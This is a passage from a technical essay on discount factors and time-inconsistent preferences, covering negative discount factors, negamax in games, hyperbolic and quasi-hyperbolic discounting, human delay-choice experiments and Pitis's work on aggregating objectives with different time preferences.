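The trader has gained 4 units, and the agent has rewards of −1 and 7 where it could have had 0 and 10. Despite the apparent exploitation, the agent is better off as judged at date 0, because −7.3 is more than −9, so only the agent at date 1 has grounds for complaint. The cancellation fee is due at date 1, when the weight is −0.9, so a loss of 3 units counts as a gain of 2.7, which more than offsets the 1 unit paid at date 0.

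If the contract costs p and cancelling it costs f, the value at date 0 is −9 − p + 0.9f. The agent at date 0 loses from the deal only if p is more than 0.9f. Suppose the trader charges 3 for the contract and 1 for cancelling it. The agent then gets rewards of −3 at date 0 and 9 at date 1. It values these at −11.1 at date 0 and 9 at date 1, so by its own judgement at each date it is worse off than without the contract.

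But the agent will accept those prices only if it expects the contract to hold, an outcome worth −3 − 5.4 = −8.4. If it foresees the cancellation, it will refuse. A trader can therefore leave the agent worse off by its own judgement at both dates only if the prices are suitable and the agent fails to predict its own behaviour. With positive weights, both fees count as losses at date 0, whatever their sizes, and the argument works in its usual form.

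### Objections to a negative factor as a model of a person

Delaying both options by one step reverses the preference between them, even if nothing else happens during the delay. If someone with γ = −0.9 chooses A over B when both are available now, they would choose B if delivery took one day and A again if it took two.

Over longer periods the results become absurd. Suppose each step is a day, and the person is choosing for the same date next year. The delay is normally 365 days, an odd number, so they prefer B. If there is a 29 February in between, the delay is 366 days and they prefer A. With weekly or monthly steps, they prefer A in both cases, because 52 and 12 are even.

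Modelers normally choose the length of a step for convenience. Pitis points out that a discount factor depends on how the model divides time, for the same reason that an annual interest rate is larger than a monthly one. A positive factor is easy to convert. For example, 0.9 a day is about 0.949 a half-day, because 0.949 × 0.949 is about 0.9. But −0.9 a day has no half-day equivalent, because no real number has a negative square. A model with a negative factor and whole-day steps therefore can't represent what the agent prefers for this afternoon.

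In the other direction, an analyst who asks about every second day finds a factor of 0.81 and no reversals at all.

A negative factor also reverses pleasure and pain. At delay 1, the dentist visit, with a reward of −5, has a value of +4.5, while A has a value of −9 and B has −5.4. A state with a reward of 0 keeps its value of 0. So for tomorrow the agent ranks the dentist first, then the state with a reward of 0, then B, then A. It ranks B above A only because B is less enjoyable. By contrast, a person whose preference changes from coffee to tea still prefers either drink to a toothache.

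The same agent never goes to the dentist. Going today is worth −5 and going tomorrow is worth 4.5, so it puts the visit off. When tomorrow arrives, it makes the same comparison and puts the visit off again. An agent with γ = 0.9 would also avoid an unpleasant visit that brought no benefit, but it would assign a negative value to a future visit.

Constant streams that begin now keep their order. Staying in A forever is worth 10/(1 + 0.9) = 5.26, and staying in B forever is worth 6/1.9 = 3.16. The agent therefore prefers the A stream, even though it prefers B at every odd delay, such as tomorrow or three days from now. Each weight is smaller in size than the one before, so the positive weight on today outweighs the combined weight on all later days.

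If the stay begins tomorrow instead, both values are multiplied by −0.9, so A forever is worth −4.74 and B forever −2.84. The agent therefore prefers A if the stay begins today but B if it begins tomorrow. The length of the stay doesn't affect which state it prefers, because the total weight always has the same sign as the weight on the first day.

### Alternating tastes

A negative discount factor fails even in its best case, a person whose tastes alternate, because its weights depend on delay rather than on the date. A diner might prefer pizza on even dates and pasta on odd dates, and know this. On an even date, a diner with these weights would plan pasta for tomorrow but want pizza once tomorrow came, whereas the real diner would plan pasta and still want it on the day.

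Date-anchored weighting ranks pizza and pasta correctly on each date. With rewards of 10 for pizza and 6 for pasta, the diner prefers pizza at date 0 and pasta at date 1. But suppose the diner can also skip dinner, for a reward of 0. On odd dates the weight is negative, so pizza lowers the plan's value, pasta lowers it less, and skipping dinner leaves it unchanged. Under this model, the diner therefore skips dinner every second day.

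If worse states are available, the model predicts that the agent will choose them. Given the choice of A, B or the dentist each day, the date-anchored agent alternates between A and the dentist. At date 0, that plan is worth 76.3, while alternating between A and B is worth 24.2.

The same factor multiplies every reward on a given date, so if the diner's taste in food switched each day, the diner would also have to switch between wanting company and solitude, and between wanting health and illness. The pattern must also repeat every two steps, so it doesn't fit the person in the earlier example who wants a red shirt for five weekdays and a green one for two weekend days.

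Separate rewards for each phase of the cycle avoid all of these problems. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (2024) defines a decision process that repeats every K steps, where each step of the cycle has its own reward function and discount factor. For the diner, K is 2. Pizza gets a reward of 10 and pasta 6 in the first phase, and these values swap in the second. Skipping dinner gets 0 in both phases, and the discount factor can be 0.9 throughout.

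The paper only requires that the product of the discount factors over the cycle be at least 0 and below 1. Taken literally, this would allow two factors of −0.9, whose product is 0.81. However, the paper cites Pitis for this condition, and in Pitis's derivation every factor has to be positive.

A value can go up and down under a positive discount factor, so this is not evidence of a negative one either. Hutter gives the example of an agent that has a positive factor γ and receives rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. On Hutter's scale, where a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1, the value of the future alternates between 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.9, these are 0.526 and 0.474. The agent's prospects are slightly better just before a reward than just after one, but its preferences stay the same.

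### A weight that changes sign only once

Someone who prefers A today and B next year expects to switch once, which might be represented by weights that turn negative once and stay negative. Suppose the weights are 1, 0.9 and 0.81 at delays 0, 1 and 2, then −0.729, −0.656 and so on from delay 3 onwards. These weights put A first for the next few days and B first from then on, but they aren't the powers of one number, so they don't come from a single discount factor.

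If the agent counts time from the present, it is always about to start preferring B but never does. At date 0 it wants B for date 3. At date 1, date 3 is two steps away, and the agent wants A for it.

If the agent counts time from date 0, its preferences change at the right date and it keeps to its plans, but its whole ranking is reversed from date 3 onwards. Three states with different rewards can be ranked in six ways, and the only new ranking a negative weight can produce is the reverse of the original. If A is worth 10, B 6 and the dentist −5, a natural change of taste would put B first, A second and the dentist last, whereas the negative weight puts the dentist first, B second and A last.

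If the model contains only two states, A and B, changing the sign of the discount weight can represent a switch from preferring A to preferring B. This fails once the model includes money. An agent that would pay 1 unit at date 3 to get B instead of A should count the payment as a cost, but a negative weight at date 3 makes it a benefit.

### Two opponents who move in turn

A minus sign in the recursion does make sense when the next decision belongs to an opponent. In a two-player game such as chess or Connect Four, whatever one player gains the other loses. Programmers often score each position from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, a convention called negamax. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, write the value of a position in this form, which with g for their discount factor is

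V = max (r − g V′).

Here r is the immediate reward for a move, V′ is the value of the resulting position to the opponent, g is a factor between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the legal moves. When g is 0.9, a position worth 10 to the opponent counts as −9 for the player who moved. Expanding the formula over several turns gives r₀ − g r₁ + g² r₂ − g³ r₃, and so on. A negative discount factor, γ = −g, would give the same weights, but here the sign changes because the turn passes to the other player, and g alone accounts for the delay.

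*Optimistic Policy Iteration for MDPs with Acyclic Transient State Structure* (2021) derives a two-player version in which one player tries to minimize the total cost and the other tries to maximize it. The usual equation takes a minimum on the first player's turns and a maximum on the second player's. The paper reverses the sign of both the costs and the values on the second player's turns, so each maximum becomes a minimum. One equation then covers both players, and the paper describes it as the single-agent equation with a "discount factor" of −1. Because a factor of −1 doesn't shrink later costs, the paper keeps the total finite by assuming that every game ends and never returns to an earlier position.

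The sign disappears if each step of the model includes a move by both players. If each single move has a factor of −0.9, a pair of moves has a factor of 0.81. *Can Large Language Models Play Games?* (2024) uses two-move steps, with an ordinary factor of at least 0 and below 1, and adds a "half-step" for the moment when only one player has moved. The objection about half-steps has an answer in games, because a move is a natural unit of time and nobody needs a preference about half a move.

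When g is below 1, the negamax equation has exactly one solution. Changing every V′ by at most ε changes r − gV′, and therefore its maximum, by at most gε. Applying the equation to a set of guesses therefore multiplies the largest error by at most g. Sargent and Stachurski use Banach's fixed point theorem to show the same for ordinary discounting, and the argument also covers negative factors because it depends only on the factor's size. If the only available move always has a reward of 10 and g is 0.9, a first guess of 0 leads to 10, then 1, then 9.1, then 1.81, and the guesses approach 5.26 from alternate sides.

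This guarantee fails at g = 1. Suppose two positions lead to each other, and each move has a reward of 10. The equations are V₁ = 10 − V₂ and V₂ = 10 − V₁, and any two numbers that add up to 10 solve them. This problem doesn't arise in games that must end. Boige and colleagues note that in a game of at most h moves, applying the equation repeatedly gives the exact values after at most h rounds.

They also trained neural networks on targets of this form for Connect Four and 7 × 7 Hex, and checked the results against perfect solvers. The learned values were more accurate than those from their version of AlphaZero, which combines neural networks with a search through possible moves.

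For a single agent with γ = −0.9, the equation still has a unique solution, but that solution doesn't give the agent's best plan. Suppose the agent chooses each day between A, with a reward of 10, and B, with a reward of 6. The equation becomes V = max(10 − 0.9V, 6 − 0.9V), which gives V = 5.26, with A chosen every day. But alternating between A and B, starting with A, is worth 24.21 when judged at date 0. The equation excludes this plan because its value for tomorrow is based on the choice that is best by tomorrow's judgement, whereas today's agent would prefer the choice that is worst by that judgement.

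The solution is thus an equilibrium between successive selves, in which each does the best it can given what the next will do. This is the right answer in a game, since the opponent will choose the move that suits them. Lattimore and Hutter also use game theory to work out what an agent should do if it knows its weighting is time-inconsistent.

Finding the best plan for the agent at date 0 takes two equations. Let M be the highest value that any plan can have and m the lowest. Then M = 10 − 0.9m, because the best plan is A today followed by the plan that tomorrow's agent would like least. Similarly, m = 6 − 0.9M, because the worst plan is B today followed by the plan that tomorrow's agent would like most. The solution is M = 24.21, the value of alternating between the two states starting with A, and m = −15.79, the value of alternating starting with B. With a positive factor, the best plan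 for today always continues with the best plan for tomorrow, so one equation is enough.

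## Reversals between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one

An agent can reverse a choice even if its rewards never change and all its weights are positive. This can happen when the two rewards arrive on different dates and the weights are not exponential. Suppose an agent can have 100 on one day or 110 on the day after, and gives a reward d days away the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + 0.2d). The two options then have these values:

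| Days until the 100 | Value of 100 | Value of 110 a day later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 110 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 34.4 | 110 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| 1 | 83.3 | 78.6 | 100 |
| 0 | 100 | 91.7 | 100 |

Thirty days before the sooner reward, the agent prefers waiting an extra day for 110 to taking 100. Once the sooner reward is less than five days away, it prefers the 100. An extra day of waiting lowers a reward's weight by a sixth if the wait starts now, but by only 1/36 if it starts in 30 days. The later reward is a tenth larger, which is enough to make up for the 1/36 reduction but not for the reduction of a sixth.

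Let S be the smaller reward, L the larger one, g the number of days between them and κ (kappa) the number that sets how steeply the weights fall, here 0.2. The two values are equal, and the preference switches, when the smaller reward is Sg/(L − S) − 1/κ days away. With the numbers above, that is 10 − 5 = 5 days. If κ were 0.05, the result would be −10, so the agent would wait for the 110 however close the 100 came.

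If both rewards came on the same date, the agent would prefer the 110 at every delay. When the dates differ, the agent weighs 10 extra units against a day's wait, and its preference reverses only because the importance of the wait changes.

### Quasi-hyperbolic weights

Economists often use a simpler rule with two parameters, β (beta) and δ (delta). A reward now has weight 1, and a reward k steps away has weight βδ^k. The δ works like an ordinary discount factor, while β applies one extra reduction to every delayed reward. If β is below 1, the agent has present bias. If β is 1, the weights are exponential.

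Let β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99, with steps of a day. The quasi-hyperbolic agent values 100 today at 100 and 110 tomorrow at 0.8 × 0.99 × 110 = 87.1, so it takes the 100. When both rewards are 30 days further off, it values them at 59.2 and 64.4 and prefers to wait for the 110. The hyperbolic agent makes the same choices but switches to the 100 earlier. One day before the 100 is available, the quasi-hyperbolic agent still prefers the 110, which it values at 86.2, compared with 79.2 for the 100. It switches only when the 100 is available immediately.

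When both rewards are in the future, β cancels and the agent compares them as an exponential agent would. The time-consistency theorem fails for these weights only because β applies to every date except the present, and each date in turn becomes the present.

### Experiments with delayed money

The economist Richard Thaler illustrated the reversal with apples. Some people might take one apple today over two tomorrow, but nobody would take one apple in a year over two a day after that. In 1981, Thaler also asked people how much they would need to receive later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $30 after three months, $60 after a year and $100 after three years. *Exponential discounting anomalies*, an online chapter on behavioural economics, converts these answers into annual discount rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent.

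A single exponential curve would give the same rate each time, but the rate needed to match each answer drops by more than three quarters from the first to the last. A hyperbolic curve fits better, though not perfectly, since the κ needed to match each answer still falls from 4 a year to 3 and then to about 1.9.

Leonard Green, Nathanael Fristoe and Joel Myerson (1994) looked for the reversal directly. They offered people hypothetical choices, such as $20 now or $50 in three months, then added the same delay to both options, such as $20 in a week or $50 in three months and a week. As the added delay grew, people switched from the smaller reward to the larger one. The researchers found the switching points for three pairs of amounts: $20 and $50, $100 and $250, and $500 and $1,250.

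Their results also count against a simple hyperbolic rule. Under hyperbolic weights, the delay to the larger reward at the switching point should rise in a straight line with the delay to the smaller one, with a slope of 2.5 for $20 and $50. Exponential weights also imply a straight line, but with a slope of 1. Most individuals' data followed a significantly curved line instead. When the researchers assumed hyperbolic weights anyway, κ fell from 0.022 for the $50 reward to 0.008 for the $1,250 reward, so people seemed to discount large sums less steeply than small ones.

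In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) also varied the delays to both rewards. Of their 36 subjects, 34 switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as both came closer. Kirby and Herrnstein concluded that the stationarity axiom, which Koopmans had used to derive exponential discounting, doesn't belong in models of human choice.

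Whether people's or animals' preferences reverse depends on the kind of reward and the length of the delays. The psychiatrist George Ainslie notes that non-human animals show the reversal, and that people show it when the reward is relief from a loud noise. But when researchers paid people small amounts of money over a single experimental session, their preferences did not reverse. With money, Ainslie finds the reversal regularly only when the delays are weeks or longer.

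Someone whose choice between the two rewards changes with the delay may still keep to an earlier plan, so in his experiment the economist Yoram Halevy asked the same people to choose at more than one date.

### Experiments with work and snacks

*Working over Time*, a 2015 article by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger, describes a longitudinal experiment in which people chose how to divide real work between dates. A companion study used money. The researchers found very little time-inconsistency in choices about money and considerably more present bias in choices about work.

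Work has a negative reward, so present bias leads people to put it off. Suppose someone can do 10 tedious tasks on one day or 11 a week later. Each task has a reward of −1, β is 0.8 and δ is 1. Ahead of time, the options are worth −8 and −8.8, so the person plans to do the 10 tasks. When the first day arrives, the options are worth −10 and −8.8, so the person puts the work off, even though this means doing an extra task.

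Choices about money may show less of this because people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that anyone who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate should discount money exponentially at that rate. Someone with a credit card can choose the 110 tomorrow, borrow 100 today and keep what is left after repaying the loan. Their choice then reflects the interest rate, regardless of how much weight they give to enjoyment today. Tedious work is harder to move to another day by borrowing.

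A meta-analysis by Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer points to a similar divide between effort and money. Researchers have documented present bias well for effort, but for money they often find a small or statistically insignificant bias. So the nearly universal reversals in Kirby and Herrnstein's study are not a safe guide to how often people abandon plans about money.

Risk also affects the measurements. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared their choices two days before a workday with their choices when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the consequence of a choice was certain. Experimenters often carry out only one of a participant's choices, picked at random, which makes the consequence of each choice uncertain. If Reddinger is right, this practice may hide much of the bias.

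In another experiment, the two options seemed to arrive on the same date. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked 200 people to choose a snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for the following week, and let them choose again when the day came. *Exponential discounting anomalies* reports that 48 per cent of men and 51 per cent of women chose a healthy snack in advance. On the day, only 25 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women did, and almost nobody switched from an unhealthy snack to a healthy one.

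No positive weights can explain the switch from the apple to the Mars bar if the only reward of a snack is the pleasure of eating it, but they can if the effects on health come later. Suppose the Mars bar gives 4 more units of pleasure on the day, while the apple brings a health benefit of 8 units ten days afterwards. With the weight 1/(1 + 0.2d), the pleasure counts as 1.67 and the benefit as 1.82 a week ahead, so the person chooses the apple. On the day, the figures are 4 and 2.67, so the person chooses the Mars bar. Including the health benefit makes this a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Hunger on the day could also explain the switch, but then the rewards themselves would have changed.

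### Naive, foresighted and committed agents

How an agent handles its reversals depends on whether it expects them. Economists call an agent naive if it assumes its later selves will follow its present plan, and sophisticated if it predicts what they will actually do. On day 0, the hyperbolic agent faces a choice between 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 31.

The naive agent plans to wait for the 110, which is worth 15.3 to it on day 0, so it refuses an offer of 15 that day in place of the later choice. But on day 30 it takes the 100, which was worth only 14.3 to it on day 0.

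The foresighted agent knows that it will take the 100 on day 30, so it ignores the 110. It compares the 15 with 14.3 and accepts the 15. Lattimore and Hutter describe this method, called backward induction, in which the agent works out what its last self will choose, then what the self before it will choose given that, and so on back to the present. In their example, the agent's favourite plan is worth 9 and a safe option is worth 8. The next self would change the favourite plan into one worth 5, so the agent takes the safe option.

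An agent that can bind itself does better still by its day-0 judgement. Locking in the 110 raises the value of its prospects from 14.3 to 15.3, so on day 0 it would pay up to about 1 unit for a binding contract. On day 30 it values the 110 at only 91.7, so it would pay up to 8.3 units to escape. The contract will hold only if breaking it costs more than 8.3 units.

Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that someone who doesn't trust themselves to clean a room tomorrow might promise a roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty, or clean half of it today. They also imagine an artificial agent that binds its later self to a plan by making that self less intelligent or corrupting its information, so that following the plan becomes safer than making a new one. They warn that the weakened self might make poor decisions, and that the method fails if the earlier self can't foresee the situations the later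 one will face.

An agent has a reason to want commitment only if it at least partly foresees its own reversals. *Working over Time* found that people who showed more present bias in how they allocated work were also more likely to want a binding commitment device, so at least some of them seem to have anticipated their reversals.

### An agent that postpones forever

Repeated reversals can leave an agent with no reward at all. In an example by Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows as the agent waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent uses constant-horizon discounting with a horizon of two steps, so it counts only rewards at the current step and the next one.

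At the first step, the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait. At the second step, its horizon includes the 3/4 available at the third, so it waits again. At each step it plans to collect the reward at the next one, so it never collects any reward.

This reversal is the opposite of the one with 100 and 110. At the first step, the agent prefers the second-step reward to the third-step one, which lies beyond its horizon. At the second step, it prefers the larger third-step reward and abandons its plan. Time-inconsistency can therefore make an agent wait too long as well as too little.

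An agent that discounts exponentially stops waiting when it planned to. With γ = 0.9, collecting at the first four steps is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583 when judged at the start, so the agent plans to collect at the third step. When it gets there, collecting immediately is worth 0.75 and waiting one more step is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it collects.

A horizon fixed to a date does not cause this problem. An agent that gives full weight to the first ten steps and none to later ones waits until the tenth step and collects 10/11. The two-step agent fails because its horizon moves forward with each step it takes.

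The two-step agent also avoids endless delay if it foresees its later choices. Suppose it expects to collect at any even-numbered step and wait at any odd-numbered one. At the first step, it waits because the next self will collect 2/3. At the second step, it collects because the next self would wait again, pushing the reward beyond the agent's horizon. No self gains by departing from this pattern.

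The opposite pattern, collecting at odd steps, is just as stable and gives the agent 1/2 at once. Lattimore and Hutter prove that their foresighted agents always have at least one stable policy, but when there are several, the theory doesn't determine which one the agent will follow. Here the first self moves first and can choose the better pattern by waiting. They regard the general ambiguity as another reason to prefer time-consistent weights.

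Small inconsistencies in an agent's discounting do limited damage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's loss from changing its plans, judged by its initial weights, is at most the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different times. Rounding errors in exponential weights are therefore almost harmless. This bound doesn't usefully limit the two-step agent's loss, because at every step the weight on one date jumps from 0 to 1.

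Programs that play games often search a fixed number of moves ahead, which gives them a moving horizon of this kind. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious postponement seems rare in these programs, presumably because few games offer rewards that keep growing just beyond that horizon.

### Reinforcement learning with general discount functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent with non-exponential weights needs a policy that can depend on time. In 2019, William Fedus and colleagues proposed approximating hyperbolic discounting by learning values under many exponential discount factors and combining the results. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl object that the resulting policy is static. It picks the same action whenever the agent is in the same state, so it can't produce a reversal that depends only on time.

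*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) takes up this objection and lets the policy vary with the step number. The method works backwards from a known final step, using the ratio of the next step's weight to the current step's weight. With the weight 1/(1 + t), that ratio is 1/2 at step 0 and 10/11 at step 9.

Suppose such an agent can have $1 at step t or $1.10 one step later. If t is 0, it takes the $1, because the $1.10 counts as only $0.55. If t is 9, it values the two equally, and if t is 365, it prefers to wait for the $1.10. These weights are anchored to step 0, so the agent never goes back on its plan. When it reaches step 365 it still waits, whereas an agent that measured delay from the current step would take the $1.

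The shape of the weights can also affect choices between risky goals. The paper describes an agent on an eight-by-eight grid that must head for one of six cells. The nearest cell has an average payoff of 20, and the next nearest 35. With a discount factor of 0.8, an agent that cares only about averages values these at 16 and 17.9 and goes to the second. With hyperbolic weights, it values them at 10 and 8.75 and goes to the nearest.

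For two risk-averse agents in the same grid, hyperbolic weights have the opposite effect and lead them to cells further away. Each step of delay at first reduces a reward's value more under the hyperbolic weights than under the factor of 0.8, but later steps reduce it less. The hyperbolic agent is therefore neither more nor less patient overall than the agent with the factor of 0.8.

The paper reports that its time-dependent policies did better than the method of Fedus and colleagues, including on Atari video games. This supports letting the policy vary with time, but doesn't show that an artificial agent should discount hyperbolically. The paper's method needs a known end date. Without one, the ratio between successive hyperbolic weights approaches 1, and the usual proof that learning converges no longer works. The paper's solution is to use the general weights up to a planning horizon and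 ordinary exponential discounting after that.

### An uncertain risk of losing the reward

Hyperbolic weights may also arise from reasonable beliefs about risk. A known, constant risk of losing a reward leads to exponential weights, but Peter Sozou argued in 1998 that the weights can be hyperbolic if that constant risk is unknown. A reward that has survived for a month probably faces a low risk, so one more day of waiting matters less.

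Schultheis and colleagues set out the mathematics. They describe a person's belief about the daily risk by a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over positive numbers, with parameters a and b. Averaging the exponential survival curves over this belief gives the probability that the reward survives for t days:

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/b)^a

With a = 1 and b = 5, this equals 1/(1 + 0.2t), the weight in the opening example. The expected risk starts at a/b, or 0.2 per day, and falls to a/(b + t) after the reward has survived t days. After 30 days it is 1/35, or about 0.029 per day.

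On day 0, a person with these beliefs prefers 100 now to 110 tomorrow, but prefers 110 on day 31 to 100 on day 30. Hyperbolic discounting implies the same preferences, but here they involve no impatience. If both rewards are still on offer on day 30, the person has learned that the risk is probably low, and gives the 110 a 35/36 chance of still being available a day later. Its expected value is therefore 106.9, so they wait as planned.

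Someone who updates their estimate of the risk as the reward survives therefore never reverses their preference. At each date their weights are the original ones multiplied by a positive constant, as the time-consistency theorem requires. To take the 100 on day 30, they would have to treat the risk as unknown all over again, as they might with a new offer from a stranger. Sozou's account can explain answers given on the same day about different delays, but it doesn't explain why people abandon a plan when only time has passed.

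The formula also shows a problem with the simplest hyperbolic weights. When a is 1 or less, a steady reward that lasts forever has infinite value, so an agent can't compare two such streams. Schultheis and colleagues therefore require a to be above 1 in their examples. Lattimore and Hutter address the problem similarly, by raising the hyperbolic weight to a power slightly above 1.

### Are the reversals irrational?

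Strotz treated reversals as a problem for the person who has them, and considered two remedies. The person can bind themselves in advance, or choose the best plan that their later selves will follow. A trader may also be able to exploit these reversals, as with a negative discount factor.

Suppose the hyperbolic agent is due to receive 100 on day 30. On day 0, a trader offers to replace this with 110 on day 31 for a fee of 0.50, and the agent accepts because the swap is worth almost 1 unit to it. On day 30, the trader offers to swap the 110 for an immediate 100, for a fee of 5. The agent accepts again, because 95 now is worth more to it than 110 tomorrow. It ends up with 95 on day 30, having also paid 0.50 on day 0, which it judges on either day to be worse than the full 100 it could have had by refusing both deals.

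Here too, a foresighted agent would refuse the first deal because it would expect the second. The two-step agent likewise postpones endlessly only because it fails to predict its own choices. But even a foresighted agent may have to pay for a contract or settle for its second-best plan, which an exponential agent never has to do.

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that the reversals are compatible with rationality as economists define it, which requires an agent to have complete and transitive preferences and to act to satisfy them as well as it can. The hyperbolic agent can meet this standard on day 0 and again on day 30. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described a person's history as a succession of selves whose preferences may conflict. They argue that one person at two times, like two different people, can disagree without either self being irrational. The philosopher Craig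 Callender has likewise argued that non-exponential discounting is often rational.

The comparison with two people has a limit. Miller and Yampolskiy themselves note that an agent can't be content with the weights its later self will use, because if it endorsed those weights, it would already use them. The agent therefore has a reason to restrain its later self, whereas one person's disagreement with another doesn't by itself justify restraining them.

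The dispute is about whether rationality concerns only preferences at a single moment or also requires preferences at different moments to agree. Pitis's axiom of dynamic consistency requires this agreement, but the economists' definition does not. Someone who rejects the axiom can still criticise the naive agent for predicting its own behaviour badly, but that criticism doesn't apply to an agent that foresees its reversals and plans around them.

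## Discount factors that vary by good, by state or over a lifetime

So far one set of weights has applied to every reward, and as long as those weights are positive, two states on the same date keep their order. An agent with a separate discount factor for each good can break this rule while keeping every factor positive. Suppose that each step of delay multiplies the reward of A by 0.5 and the reward of B by 0.9:

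| Delay | One step in A | One step in B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | A |
| 1 | 5 | 5.4 | B |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.86 | B |
| 3 | 1.25 | 4.37 | B |

The difference at delay k is now 10 × 0.5^k − 6 × 0.9^k, which has no common weight to factor out. The ratio of A's value to B's falls by four ninths with every step, from 1.67 to 0.93 to 0.51, so it can cross 1 only once. It crosses 1 only because A, which has the higher reward, is also discounted faster. If the two discount factors were swapped, A would stay ahead at every delay.

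This reversal is more believable than the one a negative factor produces, because it depends on what A and B are and not on whether the delay is odd or even. Unpleasant things also have a negative value at every delay, so the dentist visit never becomes preferable to A or B.

If the agent counts delays from the present, it doesn't keep to its plans. Today it plans to have B tomorrow, because 5.4 is more than 5. When tomorrow comes, both goods are at delay 0, where A is worth 10 and B is worth 6, so it chooses A and plans to have B the day after. An observer would see it choose A every day.

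An agent that discounts from a fixed date 0 has A on that date and B on every later date, as planned. We could describe this agent equally well with a single factor of 0.9 and a reward for A that falls from 10 to 5.56 and then to 3.09, while the reward for B stays at 6. So with date-anchored weighting, having separate factors is equivalent to a change in taste.

Separate discount factors for crisps and fruit can explain why someone wants crisps this afternoon but fruit for an afternoon next month. Unlike the hyperbolic explanation, this one doesn't depend on later health benefits, but it does require a reason why the pleasure of crisps should lose value faster with delay than the pleasure of fruit.

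### The Procrastinator's Peril

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows where such an agent can end up. Each day it chooses between work and play. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the discounted total for play plus the discounted total for work:

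| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The agent likes best to play today and work from tomorrow on. A second day of play would replace work worth 0.27 with play worth 0.25. But the next day the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again, and it goes on doing so. Pitis calls the example the "Procrastinator's Peril", because the agent ends up with the worst of the four plans. (An even worse plan exists: to work today and play ever after is worth 0.80.)

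Foresight alone doesn't get this agent to work. Playing today is worth 0.5 and working is worth 0.3 whatever it expects to do later, and today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's options. The agent would work only if its later selves reacted to what it does today. Suppose they will work as long as no earlier self has played, and play forever once one has. Then playing today is worth a total of 1.00 and working is worth 3.00, so the agent works.

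Pitis motivates the two factors by saying that the pleasure of play comes mostly today but the consequences of work come later, so work tomorrow is worth about as much as work today. However, delayed consequences don't give work a higher factor if the agent discounts exponentially. With a common factor of 0.9 and results that arrive ten steps after the work, work done k steps from now has a weight of 0.9^(k+10), which falls by a tenth with each step, as the weight on play does. The explanation holds under hyperbolic discounting, where an extra day matters less when the results are already far off.

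### Why the two objectives have no consistent combination

Pitis proves that when discount factors can differ, no method of combining separate preferences, whether by adding up the two totals for work and play or in some other way, can meet all of the following conditions. The separate preferences and the combined one must each satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, which means that the ranking of continuations is the same before and after an action. If every separate preference is indifferent between two prospects, the combined preference must be indifferent too, a condition called Pareto indifference. The method must also work for any set of separate preferences, and each of them must affect the combined preference.

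The proof relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Given the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference, the combined value has to be a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant, with the same weights in every state. Call the weights w₁ for play and w₂ for work. Now take two plans that begin with the same action and differ only afterwards. Judged after the action, they differ by D₁ in the value of play and by D₂ in the value of work. Judged before it, the weighted sum makes the difference

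w₁ × 0.5 × D₁ + w₂ × 0.9 × D₂.

Dynamic consistency gives the combined preference a discount factor of its own, g, so the same difference must also equal

g × (w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

If the plans tie for work, D₂ is 0 and g has to be 0.5. If they tie for play, D₁ is 0 and g has to be 0.9, so no single g fits both cases. Such ties exist because the agent can randomise between a plan that does well on an objective and one that does badly on it.

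An agent can therefore have several discount factors, but it can't then keep to its plans if it judges them by fixed weights and the present state alone. Pitis lets the combined reward depend on what the agent has done before, not only on the present state. The paper also leaves open the possibility that all the objectives ought to share an "objective" time preference, in which case the conflict would never arise. A robot that serves a patient wife and an impatient husband would then have to override what at least one of them wants.

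### Remembering the old weights, or letting them fade

The agent can keep to its plan if it adds a running weight for each objective to its description of the state. After every step, it multiplies each weight by that objective's discount factor and divides by g. With g set at 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play drops to 0.556 after one step. On the second day, play is worth 0.278 and work 0.3, so the agent works, as it planned. Storing these weights is much more efficient than storing the whole history, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

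The drawback is that the first day's preferences determine the choices on all later days. After ten steps the weight on play is about 0.0028, so a day of play would need a reward above 107 to outweigh a day of work with a reward of 0.3. Pitis doesn't think a later generation should have to carry out its ancestors' preferences, and so proposes two compromises.

The simpler one is to reset the weights every N steps. In the Procrastinator's Peril, the agent then plays once every N steps. The first planner loses little from this, because playing once and then working for 30 steps is already worth 3.09 whatever happens next, which is more than the 3.00 from working every day.

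The other compromise, "historical discounting", mixes the old weights with fresh ones at every step:

new weight = η × (old weight × own factor / g) + (1 − η) × starting weight.

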